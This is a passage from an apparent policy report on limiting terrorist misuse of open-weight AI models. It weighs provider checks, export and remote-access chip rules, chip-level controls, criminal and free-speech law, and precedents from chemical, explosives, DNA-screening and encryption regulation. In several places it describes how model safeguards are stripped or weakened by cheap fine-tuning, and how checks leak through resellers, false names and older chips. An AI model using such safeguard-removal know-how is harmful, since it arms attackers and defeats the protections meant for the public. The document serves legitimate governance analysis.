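People can avoid these checks by going through a reseller. If one company rents the machines and sells chatbot access to thousands of people, the provider knows only the reseller, so it would have to require the reseller to check its own users. People can also give false names, use a provider that doesn't check its customers, or run a smaller model at home. To make repeated attempts risky, as in the earlier holdout calculation, providers would need a way to warn one another about customers they flag, and customers flagged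 by mistake would need a way to clear their names.

### Export controls and remote access to chips

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Khawam explains that the June order against Anthropic used this power. The order could take effect because Anthropic still ran the models. Once a model's weights are published, there is no shipment to stop, and US export rules do not cover published software and technology.

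In January 2025 the Biden administration created the strictest American rule on model weights, an export category for very large closed models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the category exempted open-weight models unless someone had added an enormous amount of further training. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. The government never enforced the rule and formally abolished the category in November 2026.

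Just Security warns that extending export controls to open weights would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The controls would not cover an American extremist who downloaded an American model at home, because nothing would be exported.

Khawam sees more promise in chokepoints, and the computing needed for large models is an obvious candidate. On November 19, 2026, the United States began to control remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies, which could not freely buy the chips, had been able to rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing to companies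 headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters, data centres and chip factories must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

The threshold shows that the government has large-scale users of chips in mind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, across one data centre or several linked ones. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Even Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion weights, would fit on far fewer. Stored at four bits per weight, the model would take up 1.4 trillion bytes, which 18 H100s with 80 billion bytes of memory each could hold. Running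 it would require more chips for working memory, but the total would still be far below the threshold.

The rule may slow Chinese companies that want to train the next large open model. It will not stop a terrorist from running an existing one, because that takes too little computing and the rule applies according to where a company has its headquarters. The rule burdens data centres with large Chinese customers, which have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue existing services. It also burdens buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Most of these buyers now need a licence too, unless they belong to an American company.

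The customer investigations could be more useful than the licence requirement. Data centre staff who already trace the ownership of large customers could also check customers running models with their safeguards removed. But the data centre would need a much lower threshold for those checks and an incentive to do them, since the rule does not mention terrorists' use of published models.

### Controls built into chips

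A chip could enforce limits itself. One proposal relies on attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of what it is running that others can verify. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for using such controls instead of restricting downloads. A chip might, for example, log training runs or limit the computing available to jobs without attestation. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants countries that cannot train their own models to keep access to open weights.

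Gomes mainly argues that restrictions push people to places where nobody can watch them. In one case, US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. A terrorist has even more reason to avoid a restriction than someone making money or trying to get their work done, though perhaps fewer contacts who can help.

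The same argument applies to controls built into chips, because people could switch to older chips that lack them. Gomes also cites research in which training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, weakened a commercial model's safeguards. A limit low enough to stop such a small job would also stop most hobbyists and students from training anything. Chip controls would be better at detecting someone running a large service on thousands of new chips than someone removing a small model's safeguards at home.

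Gomes accepts that any such system must protect civil liberties. At a minimum, the chip should report the size and type of a job without revealing prompts or answers. An independent body should receive the reports, and the police should need a court order to link a report to a person. Outside engineers would need to inspect the design, because a government could also use a chip that stops unapproved jobs to shut down a newspaper's computers. Exempting home devices would protect most private users, but the system would then miss a terrorist who runs a model on a laptop.

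Who controls the system matters to countries as well as individuals. A Brazilian ministry might choose an open-weight model so that no foreign government could switch it off, but it would gain little if a foreign government controlled its chips. Gomes proposes an international institution with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's in nuclear technology. Such an institution might make the controls more acceptable, but the number of uncontrolled chips would keep growing while governments negotiated its creation.

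### Criminal law

US law already makes it a crime to give material support to foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist organisations, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Advocacy of Terrorism on the Internet* discusses. Support includes training, services and expert advice as well as money and weapons. Someone who knowingly set up a model stripped of its safeguards for Boko Haram could therefore be prosecuted, as could a foreign trainer who taught its commanders to use one.

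Posting a model publicly is different from giving it to a terrorist group, because the uploader may not know that any group wants it. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups, even for training in peaceful methods, but distinguished help coordinated with a group from independent speech. The ban also does not cover help for an attacker who has no group behind them, although other laws cover support for particular terrorist crimes. Prosecutors can usually charge a lone attacker with planning the attack, whichever model they used.

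Broadly defined criminal offences can also make companies remove lawful material. *The Long Online Shadow of Material Support Laws* (Douek, 2025) describes how YouTube refused a US senator's request in 2008 to remove every video mentioning or featuring Islamic terrorist organisations. Since then, almost all platforms have adopted broad bans on content related to terrorism. Repository operators who fear prosecution might likewise delete collections of extremist text that moderators use to train filters.

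Legislators could instead make malicious modification of a model a separate crime, but "malicious" is hard to define. Requiring proof that the modifier meant to help an attack would cover few cases that existing laws miss, but covering anyone who could foresee misuse would include nearly everyone who has published a model with its safeguards removed, as well as researchers who study how safeguards fail. Gomes lists criminal and civil liability for foreseeable harms among the possible responses, but acknowledges that liability mainly influences commercial actors.

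The British government took a narrower approach to child sexual abuse in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The proposed offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. It does not cover a general image generator just because somebody could misuse it. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment allowing authorised AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images, since testers otherwise risked committing a crime when they checked a model's safeguards.

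A terrorism offence could copy both features. It might cover a model that someone had trained on bomb manuals to help attackers, and protect authorised testers such as Tech Against Terrorism. It would not cover most models stripped of their refusals, because their makers typically removed refusals in general, with no particular crime in mind. That gap is probably acceptable, since prosecuting thousands of hobbyists would take police time away from investigating people who are planning attacks. Even for a model the offence covered, police would have to identify an uploader who may be anonymous and in another country.

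### Free-speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment restricts what the American government can do about published weights, but not what a private company chooses to host. Hugging Face can delete a model for almost any reason, but the constitutional limits would apply if officials forced it to by threatening punishment.

Lawyers disagree about whether weights count as speech. One Lawfare article argues that language models are built from expression and have a strong claim to full protection as speech. The government would then have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. Another Lawfare article replies that a chatbot's answers are hard to see as one person communicating with another, since its makers may not know or believe what it tells people. That article still accepts that some laws on AI could raise free-speech issues. In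 the 1990s a court protected the source code of an encryption program, but people can read source code and cannot make sense of a list of billions of weights.

Whether the First Amendment protects model weights may matter less for a licensing system than it seems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably does not, but they also conclude that restricting open release would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government would be blocking expression before it takes place. American courts view such restraints with great suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

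A 1965 Supreme Court ruling shows what such protections could look like. Maryland required a board to approve films before cinemas showed them, and the Court held that such a board must decide quickly and must go to court to justify any ban. For model weights, this would suggest published criteria, a short deadline and prompt review by a judge, with the government having to prove the danger. A classified test like the one in the June executive order would fit badly with those requirements if it became compulsory, because a developer can't easily challenge a standard it isn't allowed to see.

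These protections would also help keep a licensing rule narrow. A ban on any model that "could assist terrorism" would cover every capable model, since all of them could help a terrorist plan a journey. The government could more easily defend a limit on models that, in a repeatable test, gave accurate instructions for making a chemical weapon.

### One stripped model, seven responses

Suppose an anonymous user removes the refusals from a capable model with 70 billion weights, which its developer had published under the Apache 2.0 licence. The user uploads the result to Hugging Face on a Monday, and people download it 1,000 times a day. A researcher reports it on Thursday. By then a small company is selling access to a copy on rented machines. The table shows how each measure would work in this case if governments and companies had adopted all of them.

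| Measure | Trigger | Who acts | What follows | Whom it reaches | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The researcher's report | Hugging Face | It deletes the file and may close the account | People without a copy | Other sites and private drives |
| Licence | A breach of its terms | The original developer | Nothing, because Apache 2.0 allows the change | Companies, if the licence were stricter | Anonymous users ignore it |
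| Provider check | The model fails a refusal test | The inference provider | It asks the company about itself and its users, and may refuse service | People who can't run the model themselves | Home use, false names and other providers |
| Remote-access rule | A large Chinese customer | Exporters, data centres and the US government | Nothing, because the model needs only a few chips | Companies renting hundreds of chips | Small jobs fall below the threshold |
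| Controls in chips | A large job without attestation | The chip's controller | The job slows or stops | Users of new data-centre chips | Older chips and small jobs |
| Criminal law | Evidence of intent or support for a group | Police and prosecutors | An investigation, perhaps a trial | People the police can identify | Anonymous users and foreign countries |
| Licensing of weights | A planned release | A government agency | Nothing now, because the original is already public | Developers before they publish | Foreign developers and existing copies |

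If Hugging Face removes the stripped version of the model on Friday, people will have downloaded it about 4,000 times. At the same rate, they would have downloaded it 30,000 times over 30 days. Removal therefore prevents up to 26,000 downloads, or 13,000 if half of the people blocked find another copy. If one in 10,000 of the remaining 13,000 people had violent plans, removal would keep the stripped version from one or two potential attackers and about 13,000 others. Most of the others could still use the original model with its safeguards, so they would lose fairly little, but security researchers who needed the stripped version would lose more.

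A check by the provider selling access to the model affects fewer people and could do more about those who pose a serious threat, because someone can investigate its customers' requests. Hugging Face could help by giving providers the model file's fingerprint before deleting the file. It should also keep the upload records for a limited time, in case the police later find the model on a suspect's computer and need to learn who made it.

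## Precedents from chemicals, explosives and synthetic DNA

Governments and companies controlled dual-use goods long before open-weight models existed. Chemical plants produce substances that can kill, shops have sold bomb ingredients, and laboratories order synthetic DNA that encodes parts of viruses. As with open-weight models, nearly all customers are harmless, suppliers compete, and an attacker may need only one careless supplier.

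The table lists five attempts to deal with this problem. They mainly concern physical goods, which get used up and are missing from the owner's stock if stolen. A model file can be reused indefinitely and copied without removing the original, so only some of the lessons carry over.

| Arrangement | In force since | What it controls | Who moved first | How lawful users keep access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
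| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Toxic chemicals intended as weapons | Governments, with help from industry | Peaceful purposes stay legal |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Exports useful for chemical and biological weapons | 15 exporting countries | Export licences |
| EU rules on explosives precursors | 2014, replaced in 2021 | Sales of bomb ingredients | EU governments | Weaker products for the public, checks for professionals |
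| DNA screening | About 2010 | Orders for dangerous genetic sequences | The largest suppliers | Proof of a legitimate purpose |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Non-state actors' access to weapons of mass destruction | The Security Council | Existing treaty rights stay the same |

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Many toxic chemicals have lawful uses. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, therefore restricts toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. It treats them as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

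Quantity matters because it is evidence of intent. A water company can explain why it has several tonnes of chlorine, but someone with the same amount in a garage probably can't. Downloads of a model offer no such evidence, since a terrorist and a student each need one copy. The amount of computing a customer rents is a little more informative, but mostly about the size of the operation.

The purpose test also covers chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family. The treaty's members did not list that family until 2019, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. A law on AI could have the same advantage if it banned knowingly supplying a model of any size for an attack.

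Inspectors cannot read intentions, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that the WTO describes as having "little or no use" for permitted purposes, and the treaty restricts trade in them most tightly. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects a selection of them. Whether an activity is illegal depends on its purpose, and inspectors use the lists to decide where to go. Governments could take a similar approach to AI by broadly banning assistance with attacks and requiring tests of only the most capable models.

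Chemical companies had reason to oppose the treaty, because inspectors might learn trade secrets or interrupt production. But they earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, and Iraq's use of them in the 1980s had embarrassed the Western companies that had sold it ingredients. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly backed a global ban. They also helped design the inspections, partly through trial visits to working plants.

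They also had an economic reason, because the treaty restricts members' trade in some listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it. In 1997 the main American chemical trade association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

MacCarthy's proposal to make access to the American market depend on following safety rules relies on a similar incentive. The rest of the comparison is less encouraging, because chemical companies gave up a use of their products that they did not want, whereas a developer that withholds a model's weights gives up the product itself.

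The treaty's clearest result is that, by July 2023, member governments had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria's government used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Islamic State made and used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, where it held territory that inspectors could not visit. The OPCW accepts in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* that terrorists or lone individuals could still make such weapons, even at home. Nobody can count the attacks that the treaty prevented. It probably helps most against terrorists by requiring every member to make the banned activities a crime, so that police can act on a private laboratory before anyone uses what it makes.

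### The Australia Group

Iraq had bought many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons legally. In 1985 Australia brought together 15 exporting countries to agree on which goods should need an export licence. They formed the Australia Group, which now consists of 42 countries and the EU. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Members maintain common lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

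The members also agree that if one government refuses an export, the others will consult it before approving essentially the same sale. A buyer refused by Germany therefore cannot simply go to a Japanese company. Inference providers could copy the rule for customers who want to run a stripped model at scale. It would be of little use to repositories, because it depends on licences that name the buyer and take weeks to process, whereas downloads take minutes and may be anonymous.

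Some DNA suppliers screen orders against the group's lists, and Singapore, which is not a member, has adopted them in its export law. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that Singapore's export controls cover synthetic DNA, but its law on domestic use and transfer lists only natural pathogens. A country can therefore adopt a common list for exports without applying it to its own residents. American export controls would similarly miss an extremist in the United States who downloaded an American model.

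Developing countries have long complained that the group denies them goods for peaceful industry. They can point to the preamble of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which members express a wish to "promote free trade in chemicals". An exporters' club for AI would face a similar complaint. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. Many of the other countries depend on open weights for any AI they can run themselves.

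The Australia Group operates without China or Russia. A coalition on open-weight models could hardly do the same, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. Outsiders can't judge how many weapons the group has prevented, because governments rarely publish the export licences they refuse, and a refusal doesn't show that the buyer wanted a weapon.

### Bomb ingredients in the European Union

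Explosives precursors are chemicals that can be used to make bombs, although most people buy them for ordinary reasons. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. Rules on selling precursors had applied since 2014, but after the Paris and Brussels attacks the Commission concluded that the chemicals were still too easy to get, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018). Stricter rules took effect in February 2021.

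The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) lists restricted and reportable chemicals separately and sets a concentration limit for each restricted one. Shops can sell weaker products to anyone, but members of the public need a licence for anything above the limit, and countries can choose not to issue licences. Where they do, applicants must show that they need the stronger product, and officials consider whether an alternative would do, how the applicant would store the product and whether they have a criminal record.

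The Commission's list, which covers the 27 EU members and Norway, records an outright ban in 17 countries and licences for at least some chemicals in eight. It does not specify which system the other three use. A hobbyist can therefore legally buy a chemical in one country that is banned in another.

Professionals, including part-time farmers, can buy stronger products without a licence. The seller must check who they are, what work they do and what they want the chemical for, and keep a record of this for 18 months. For chemicals on either list, sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A transaction might be suspicious if the customer can't explain the purchase or wants an unusual amount. Businesses must also report significant thefts and disappearances.

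The design spares most people any trouble. Someone buying a weak cleaning product needs no documents, a farmer answers a few questions, and only an amateur who wants the strong version must apply to the government. Training a model in separable modules and giving only approved users the full version would follow the same pattern. Theft reporting would be harder to replicate, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

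There is little evidence on whether the rules work. All five attacks on the Commission's list happened after the first rules took effect and before the present ones did. Five attacks are too few to show that the first rules failed and the second succeeded, and Islamic State also lost its territory during those years. The Commission set up a monitoring programme in 2020 and consulted the public in spring 2025 for a formal evaluation, but it had published no findings by November 2025. The number of suspicious sales that shops report will not show whether the rules work either, since an increase could mean that more people are trying to make bombs or that shops are paying more attention.

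Bomb-makers also use up the chemicals they buy and have to return for more, which gives sellers several chances to notice suspicious purchases, whereas someone who downloads a model never needs to return. The closest match to a chemical seller is an inference provider, whose customers come back every time they use the model.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends them. A researcher might use that DNA to develop a vaccine or a diagnostic test. The same service could help someone make a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample of it.

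The DNA synthesis industry began to explore screening orders about 20 years ago. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that companies acted partly to ensure that any later government requirements would be well reasoned. They also had a warning in 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA to a British newspaper without properly vetting it as a buyer. Around 2010, several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen their orders.

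*Screening State of Play*, based on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the field, describes the usual process for screening DNA orders. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and connection to a trusted organisation, and software compares the order with known dangerous sequences. If there is a match, an employee reviews it and asks the customer about the work, safety procedures and any export licence. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, consortium members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutions and companies doing legitimate research.

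The consortium also includes companies from rival countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) notes that China has no national screening policy but that its major suppliers BGI and Tsingke take part. American rules reward foreign companies that screen by letting them sell to federally funded researchers. Chinese developers of open-weight models might likewise accept a common standard before their government does, if doing so gave them access to customers they wanted.

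### Holdouts, failed tests and false alarms

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Two of the four authors work for organisations that provide screening tools, but the figure is consistent with interviews in which researchers in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening. The figure probably overstates the lack of screening, because some companies may screen without publicising it and the largest ones do screen. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

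Screening costs money, and many of the suppliers that don't screen orders operate in countries without rules on it. Most of them don't seem to object to screening itself. A supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster, which puts companies that screen at a disadvantage, so large suppliers want a law that applies to everyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, quotes Emily Leproust, chief executive of the supplier Twist Bioscience, as saying that most companies are "good actors" but some are not.

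DNA suppliers in the consortium failed one test almost as often as those outside it. Researchers posing as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of them shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the virus's genome. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, so 24 of the 25 other suppliers must have shipped them too.

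The most useful finding for anyone planning a coalition on open-weight models is that a simple deception got past nearly all of the consortium's members, even though the consortium had a written protocol, committed members and more than a decade of experience. If repositories and inference providers promise to check their customers, someone should regularly test them with fake customers.

The main burden of screening comes from false alarms. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* estimates that suppliers flag about 5% of orders and that reviewing one flag can take several hours. If each review took three hours, 1,000 orders would lead to 50 flags and 150 hours of work. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that people who commented on the US government's guidance also named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost. As DNA gets cheaper, that cost makes up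 more of the price.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a much lower cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers are legitimate. If that £0.95 per order also had to cover the 150 hours in the example, reviewers would earn about £6 an hour. The two estimates presumably assume different flagging rates or kinds of review.

Better software can avoid many false alarms. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a test of SecureDNA, a screening system, on more than 150,000 real sequences made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. Only 0.85% contained a match to a controlled organism or human virus. More than half of those matches came from human viruses that no regulation covers, and others were harmless sequences from regulated microbes. These two groups made up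 0.59% of all the sequences, which leaves at most 0.26%, or about one in 380, that could be regulated sequences with a dangerous function.

A chatbot filter can't easily match the screening of DNA orders. Software can compare an ordered sequence with those of known pathogens, and a flagged customer can show a licence or name an employer. There is no comparable list for checking requests for help with planning.

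### Rules on DNA orders in late 2026

Under a policy the United States issued on November 5, 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of a DNA sequence), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test suppliers and their software. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

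The government is using its money to influence companies it does not directly regulate. The penalties fall on buyers, who can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Terrorists are even less likely to have federal grants, so the policy will stop them only if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers, which the policy encourages but does not require.

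*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science, quotes researchers who welcomed the policy but found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that buyers could still avoid detection by splitting orders between suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, apply only to new machines. These will have to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. Controls built into AI hardware would be weakened in the same way, because thousands of older chips would lack them.

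Two bills in Congress would extend screening to suppliers' private customers. They have bipartisan support, and in June 2026 researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter published by GEN (*Open Letter*, 2026). AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a universal requirement would make screening cheaper through economies of scale and stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. Mehta and Hopkins, however, warn that large suppliers can more easily afford to comply and may use the rules to keep out small competitors. Independent screening companies that small suppliers could hire would reduce that risk.

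Britain relies on voluntary guidance that its science department published in October 2024. In August, ministers were considering a legal requirement, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

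They also estimate that American buyers make 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and that American rules could affect roughly half of all orders because foreign suppliers want to sell to those buyers. The estimate of half assumes rules that cover the whole American market, so the present policy will probably affect fewer orders.

### Why this chokepoint does not depend on the model

Someone might get a plan for a biological weapon from an open-weight model running on a private laptop with its safeguards removed. To carry it out with synthetic DNA, they would still need a supplier or a synthesiser. A supplier can check the sequence and the customer without knowing that AI was involved. Better screening also helps against misuse of every model already in circulation, including those whose weights developers published years ago.

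DNA suppliers can keep some of their weaknesses secret, too. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set out goals for 2030 that include leaving attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. They also want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would be detected 72% of the time. The other 28% of attempts would get through, but each failed order could lead to a police report. A repository of AI models can't create the same uncertainty, because anyone can look up which models it hosts.

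AI can also weaken this chokepoint. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies in which AI redesigned proteins so that they kept their function but no longer resembled the versions that screening software recognises. Suppliers updated their software, but in later tests performance varied between tools and short fragments were still hard to detect. The lists will need constant revision, and NIST's work on them depends on funding that it may not get.

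Gronvall adds that people can modify existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether an outbreak was deliberate or natural. DNA screening also does not affect bombings and shootings, which are far more common than biological attacks. Precursor rules can hinder some bombings, but sellers have no comparable material to withhold from an attacker who needs only a knife, a car or a computer.

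### Resolution 1540

Suppliers that don't screen often operate in countries that have never required screening. The UN Security Council faced a similar problem in 2004, after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. It feared that terrorists could benefit from the same kind of trade wherever national laws were weak. On April 28 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member.

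The resolution forbids governments to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain them, secure the relevant materials, and control their borders and exports. Rivals could accept these duties because the resolution set no new rules for their own arsenals. It states that it does not change any state's rights or obligations under the existing weapons treaties. China got the sponsors to remove a reference to intercepting shipments. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, voted in favour.

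A similar resolution on AI could require every country to outlaw knowingly supplying a model for a terrorist attack, without limiting what governments do with their own models. The United States and China might accept that more readily than a rule about publishing weights, which would affect their companies. The resolution would mainly add something in countries that don't already prosecute people who help terrorists.

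Governments have carried out Resolution 1540 very unevenly. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent the Security Council's committee at least one report, but a report may describe a law that nobody enforces. The committee can't punish a country that does too little. It mainly reviews reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it. Its reviews have found fewer controls on biological materials than on nuclear or chemical ones. Even a country with strong laws can leave gaps. France now lists synthetic DNA alongside natural pathogens but has not told suppliers how to screen orders.

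Uneven enforcement would matter even more for model weights, because a single country that doesn't enforce the rules can supply everyone. The resolution's existing duties on biological materials may therefore be more useful against AI-assisted attacks than a new duty on weights. The Security Council could press members to apply those existing duties to DNA suppliers without first reaching an agreement about AI.

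Many of those suppliers would need help. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science has developed a screening tool, the Common Mechanism, with experts from four continents. It is hosted in Switzerland so that it does not appear tied to any one country's system. Zakaria and colleagues warn that suppliers may give up if governments demand the most advanced screening from the start. They recommend that suppliers begin by checking orders against recognised lists of dangerous sequences, verifying customers' institutional email addresses and recording each order.

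## Precedents from software, finance and online platforms

Unlike DNA, which a supplier has to make and ship for every order, software, money and videos can cross the world in seconds at almost no cost, as model weights can. The table lists five attempts to keep them from criminals, terrorists or hostile governments. In each case, many more people had lawful uses for the same thing.

| Case | What governments or companies did | Lawful users affected | Correction | What anyone has measured |
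|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Required export licences, even for published code | Researchers and software companies | Exempted published code from 2000 | Very little |
| Intrusion software | Agreed in 2013 to license the export of hacking tools | Security researchers and defenders | Exempted two defensive purposes in 2017 | Very little |
| Cobalt Strike | Took down unlicensed copies from 2023 | Probably few | None needed so far | A steep fall in several counts |
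| Terrorist financing | Told countries in 2001 to protect charities from misuse | Charities and the people they help | Narrowed the text in 2023 | Little about practice since then |
| Terrorist content | Shared fingerprints of files from 2016 | Witnesses, journalists and investigators | Restored some videos and preserved some evidence | Files listed and removed, not attacks prevented |

### Encryption

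Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition, so anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. The rule also applied to posting code on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Officials worried that strong encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages.

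Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department said he needed a licence, and Bernstein sued. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department that year, but the judge ruled against the new rules too in August 1997. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, that order protected anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle. The judge then suspended the order while the government appealed.

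The appeals court agreed with Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules burdened scientific expression before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that exporters had few other ways to fight a refusal, because courts almost never reviewed these decisions. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it never became a binding precedent.

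The government relaxed the rules anyway. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online as long as they emailed the government its location. In a 2011 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2011) confirmed that companies could also offer mass-market encryption software for free and anonymous download from anywhere. In 2021 the bureau dropped the email requirement for most published code, which the law firm Goodwin called "a subtle but important win for free speech" in *Spring Cleaning* (2021). Another law firm, Thompson Hine, notes that publishers still have to send an email about "non-standard cryptography". This mostly means methods that no standards body has approved.

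US export restrictions on encryption also harmed lawful users other than researchers. For much of the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners a weaker form of encryption, with keys short enough for a government to break. In 2015 security researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still supported it, and that attackers could trick them into using it. The restrictions were therefore still making Americans less secure 15 years after the government relaxed them.

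It is hard to know whether the encryption controls hampered many criminals or hostile governments. Programmers in other countries could write strong encryption themselves, just as Chinese companies can now publish strong models whatever the US government decides.

The comparison with encryption favours open weights less than it may seem to. Strong encryption benefits almost everyone who uses the internet, including police forces and banks. It helps a terrorist hide a plan but not make a weapon. A government could reasonably allow anonymous downloads of encryption software but not of a model that gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. It would still have to address the free-speech objections to licensing weights.

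The email notice may be the most useful part of the encryption rules to copy, because it informed the government without making anyone wait for permission. But officials could do little with a notice about code that was already online. If developers of the most capable open-weight models sent one a month before publishing the weights, testers would have much longer than the 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the planned release of its weights. Sending a notice would take almost no effort, but the delay would matter to a developer racing a competitor.

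### Intrusion software

By the early 2010s, companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against their critics. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology, responded in 2013. Its 41 members agreed to require licences for certain exports connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it works.

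The control covered the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. This spared anyone who merely had a malicious program on a computer, but "technology for development" also described a lot of defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that attackers could use it, because software companies may ignore a report without proof. Writing such a program takes much the same knowledge as writing spyware.

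Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, shared the aim of protecting activists and dissidents but warned that the definitions' wording would do extensive harm to security research and defensive software. They proposed a different definition. Seven months later, in May 2015, the US government proposed a rule that used the Wassenaar wording.

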